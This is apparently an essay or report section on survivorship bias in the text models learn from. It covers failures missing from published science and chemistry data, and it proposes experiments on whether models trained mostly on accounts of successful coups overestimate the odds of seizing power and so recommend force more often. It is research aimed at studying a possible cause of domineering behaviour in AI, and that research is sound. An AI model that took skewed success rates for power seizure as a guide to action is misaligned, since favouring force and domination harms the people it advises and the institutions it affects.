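Science is a good place to look for an answer, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and some registries list experiments before anyone knows the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but has not yet run the experiment.

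In the closest existing results, models overestimated failure rather than underestimating it. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed. About 75 percent had. The average forecast ranged from 66 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71 percent for GPT-5.5, so all four models were too pessimistic. Their memories erred in the same direction. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped early, 30 percent had been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53 percent.

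A trial can be completed and still find that the drug does not work. Few of the stopped trials had ended because the treatment was ineffective, and Fezzi included only trials with posted results. Still, the forecasts are evidence against the idea that models trained on a literature full of successes will expect success everywhere.

Models seem to neglect negative results when they propose ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent research papers and asked for hypotheses. The papers' own authors rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent (0.8 percent of papers), but every model did so far less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the authors made such a prediction, no model did.

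Bao and colleagues suggest that unpublished negative results may be one cause. Post-training could be another, since it can make models too agreeable, but base models, which have not had it, did not consistently do better. The test also measures what models propose without measuring how likely they rate it, so a model could propose that a drug works while assigning that only a 10 percent probability.

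*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found almost no sign of another possible source of optimism, a preference for one's own ideas, when models forecast the results of experiments they had proposed. The best of the five models explained about half of the variation in results, and all five underestimated large changes.

### Measured effects of missing failures

Lee cites a comparison from psychology that suggests how many negative results go unpublished. Among 152 standard papers, 96 percent reported positive results. Among 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome, 44 percent did. By the earlier formula for recorded odds, selection alone could produce this gap if positive results were about 30 times as likely as negative ones to be published (odds of 24 in the standard papers and 0.79 in the others). The true ratio may be smaller,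 because researchers may save the guaranteed format for riskier ideas and can sometimes reach a positive result in a standard paper by trying several analyses.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. Its rough figures for psychology are 92 and 36 percent, a gap of 56 points. Both figures are about published hypotheses, so the gap measures false successes in the record rather than failures missing from it. Chauhan also estimates that AI research systems could amplify the bias 2.18 times, but that number comes from multiplying three assumed factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), not from observing a working system.

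Chemistry has better evidence, because chemists can run the failed experiments again. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Strieth-Kalthoff and others of why models trained on published reactions predict poorly. Even with tens of thousands of published examples, the models' average errors were 15 percent or more, compared with about 5 percent for models trained on systematically varied experiments. When the team gave its training data the same mix of successes and failures as the published literature, the correlation between predictions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The effect was larger with smaller training sets.

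This is probably the clearest measurement of how missing failures mislead a learning system, since the researchers changed the mix of outcomes themselves. The same study also found that in one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published examples used the same reagent, and that copying this imbalance raised the prediction error by about 30 percent. Similarly, a model might learn less about seizing power from a corpus with a thousand books about Napoleon than from one with a few dozen varied cases.

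Adding missing failures to the training data can help, but how much depends on what else the model has to learn from. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model trained on reactions from patents and tested how well it predicted the products of successful reactions.

| Successful reactions available | Trained on successes only | Reinforcement learning using 748 failures as well |
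|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% correct | 58.6% correct |
| 220 | 68.5% correct | 63.2% correct |

With only 22 successes, ordinary training on them brought no improvement, and the method that used failures did better. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better. The two methods differ in more than their data, so the failures may not explain the whole difference in results. These failures were also artificial, but the method brought a small gain on real laboratory data too.

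*FREA* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether reactions are feasible, made a cleaner comparison. It trained two copies of a model on the same real reactions for the same length of time, and also taught one to rank each real reaction above a computer-generated bad one. That copy scored 75.2 and the other 71.4 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, though each result comes from a single training run.

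Both experiments tested whether failures help a model recognize what works. A model could get better at this and still misjudge how often chemists' attempts succeed. Similarly, a model could learn that coup plotters need the support of the capital's garrison without learning how few of them get it.

### Describing and filling the gaps

Archivists often describe who assembled a collection and what it leaves out. *The Power of Absence* (Sherman, Morisson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2020 paper by Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru that urged AI researchers to learn from archivists about consent, power, inclusivity, transparency, and ethics and privacy. Sherman and colleagues add that some gaps can never be filled, and warn that quick fixes to a system's output draw attention away from the reasons for the gap. One of their examples is the papers of Thomas Jefferson, who used a copying machine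 of his own design to preserve the documents he selected. The collection would reflect his choices however carefully later archivists looked after it.

Useful documentation for a training corpus would list the shares of text about coups that come from news, scholarship and fiction, and the kinds of failure that these sources were unlikely to record. This would not change what the model learned, but it would help researchers estimate recording rates, which they need to work back from the record to the true success rate.

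Scanning neglected sources would change the corpus itself. In the earlier example, chroniclers recorded 18 successful and 8 failed attempts at domination, a success rate of 69 percent when the true rate was 20 percent. If archivists scanned court files about another 32 failures, the recorded rate would fall to 31 percent. But adding more court files would make the record of blackmail less accurate, because those files already overrepresent failures. The choice of what to scan should therefore depend on which outcomes are missing. No study appears to have measured how scanning such sources changes a model's estimates.

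In chemistry, failures are easiest to record when they happen. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, recommends electronic lab notebooks that store every result in a standard format. People plotting to seize power, however, have good reasons not to keep such records.

### Labels and complete lists

Developers could also label text by its source during training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that models learn to rely more on trustworthy text, which fits Berglund and colleagues' finding about conflicting descriptions. But a reliable source can still be incomplete, like the list of usurpers in the books of Kings. A useful label would have to describe how events were selected for the source, for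 example "includes only people who took the throne". No one has tested whether a model would use such a label to adjust its estimates.

A more direct remedy is to add documents that report every known attempt. In the earlier example of attempts to seize a throne, the corpus has 50 texts about successes for every 20 about failures, so 71 percent are about successes. To match the true success rate of 20 percent, it would need another 180 texts about failures for every 20 it already has. A one-page table of attempts contains the same information, but a model might learn to reproduce the table while still basing its other predictions on the stories.

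Lee has proposed an experiment that could help decide which records to add. Models would forecast the results of clinical trials after reading about other trials that succeeded, that failed, or both. Some descriptions of failures would include an explanation and others would not. Lee expects that reading only about successes will make forecasts worse, and that explanations will help. The proposal separates flawed experiments from sound ones that found no effect, and puts unclear cases in a third group.

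That sorting would be harder for coups. If a plot collapsed because a drunken officer talked, one reader might call it bad luck and another might say that plots with dozens of members usually leak. Participants often have a reason to blame bad luck, just as the German generals had a reason to blame Hitler for their defeats.

### Measuring the skew in a corpus

Researchers could begin to test the claim about winners' texts directly by sorting a random sample of passages from an open corpus such as Dolma 3, as proposed earlier. A language model could do most of the sorting, with people checking some of its answers. The researchers should count both texts and separate events, since a hundred articles may describe the same coup.

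They would then compare the corpus with the most complete lists available, such as Powell and Thyne's list of 457 coup attempts. Suppose the corpus mentions 220 of the 227 successful coups but only 184 of the 230 failed ones. It would then include 97 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures, and 54 percent of the coups in it would be successes, compared with just under 50 percent on the list. The skew could be much larger if researchers counted texts instead of coups. Researchers should choose cases from the list, not from memory. Kong and colleagues warn that survivorship bias becomes acute when people write test questions after the outcomes are known.

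### Asking models for success rates

Next, the researchers would ask base models how likely various attempts are to succeed. They could ask for a percentage, or use the earlier method of comparing two endings of the same story.

One of the two problems Fezzi's study identifies is that models recognize the cases they are tested on. When Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrollment figure from the trial descriptions, Claude still supplied the exact eight-digit registry number for 69 percent of them. Claude's score for ranking completed trials above stopped ones, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.90 to 0.72 on trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, although those trials may also have been harder to predict. A model that recognizes a coup can likewise recall the outcome instead of estimating it, so a test of coups should use invented countries or attempts that happened after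 the model's training data ended.

A description can also give away the result. The registry lists how many patients a trial enrolled, but for a stopped trial this is the number enrolled before it stopped. The number of soldiers who joined a coup has the same problem, because more soldiers join when the coup seems to be winning. The prompt should include only what the plotters could have known beforehand.

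Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 percent of real coup attempts succeed, that 60 percent of the attempts mentioned in the corpus succeed, and that 75 percent of the texts about coup attempts describe successes. The model's average estimate of the success rate would then suggest how it had learned from the corpus.

| Model's estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 50% | It corrects for missing failures |
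| About 60% | It follows the number of recorded events |
| About 75% | It follows the amount of text |
| About 90% | It exaggerates the skew |

Researchers should ask the same questions about nonviolent campaigns. A model that overestimates the success of force and nonviolence by the same amount is too optimistic in general, not biased toward force.

### Changing the share of failures

A match between a model's estimates and its corpus would only be a correlation. To test whether missing failures cause the error, researchers could run the experiment proposed earlier, training one copy of a model on accounts of plots in which 20 percent succeed and another on accounts in which 70 percent succeed. They could train a third copy on the 70 percent set plus an explanation that most failures are missing from it. If this copy's estimates fell toward 20 percent, that would show that the model can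 correct for a gap described in its training text. A fourth copy could be trained on unrelated text to measure the effect of extra training alone. Each version would need several training runs, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

The researchers would measure estimates and conduct before and after post-training. For conduct, they could ask each model to advise someone who wants to take over a company, or have it play crisis games whose rules do not make force effective. If only the estimates differ, the skew has changed what the model expects without making it more domineering.

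If the models' behavior differs too, the researchers could repeat the tests with the true success rate stated in the prompt. If the model that read mostly about successful plots then behaves like the one that read mostly about failed ones, its overestimate of the success rate probably made it more aggressive. If it still recommends force more often, the stories probably changed something else, such as how normal force seems or how much the model values winning.
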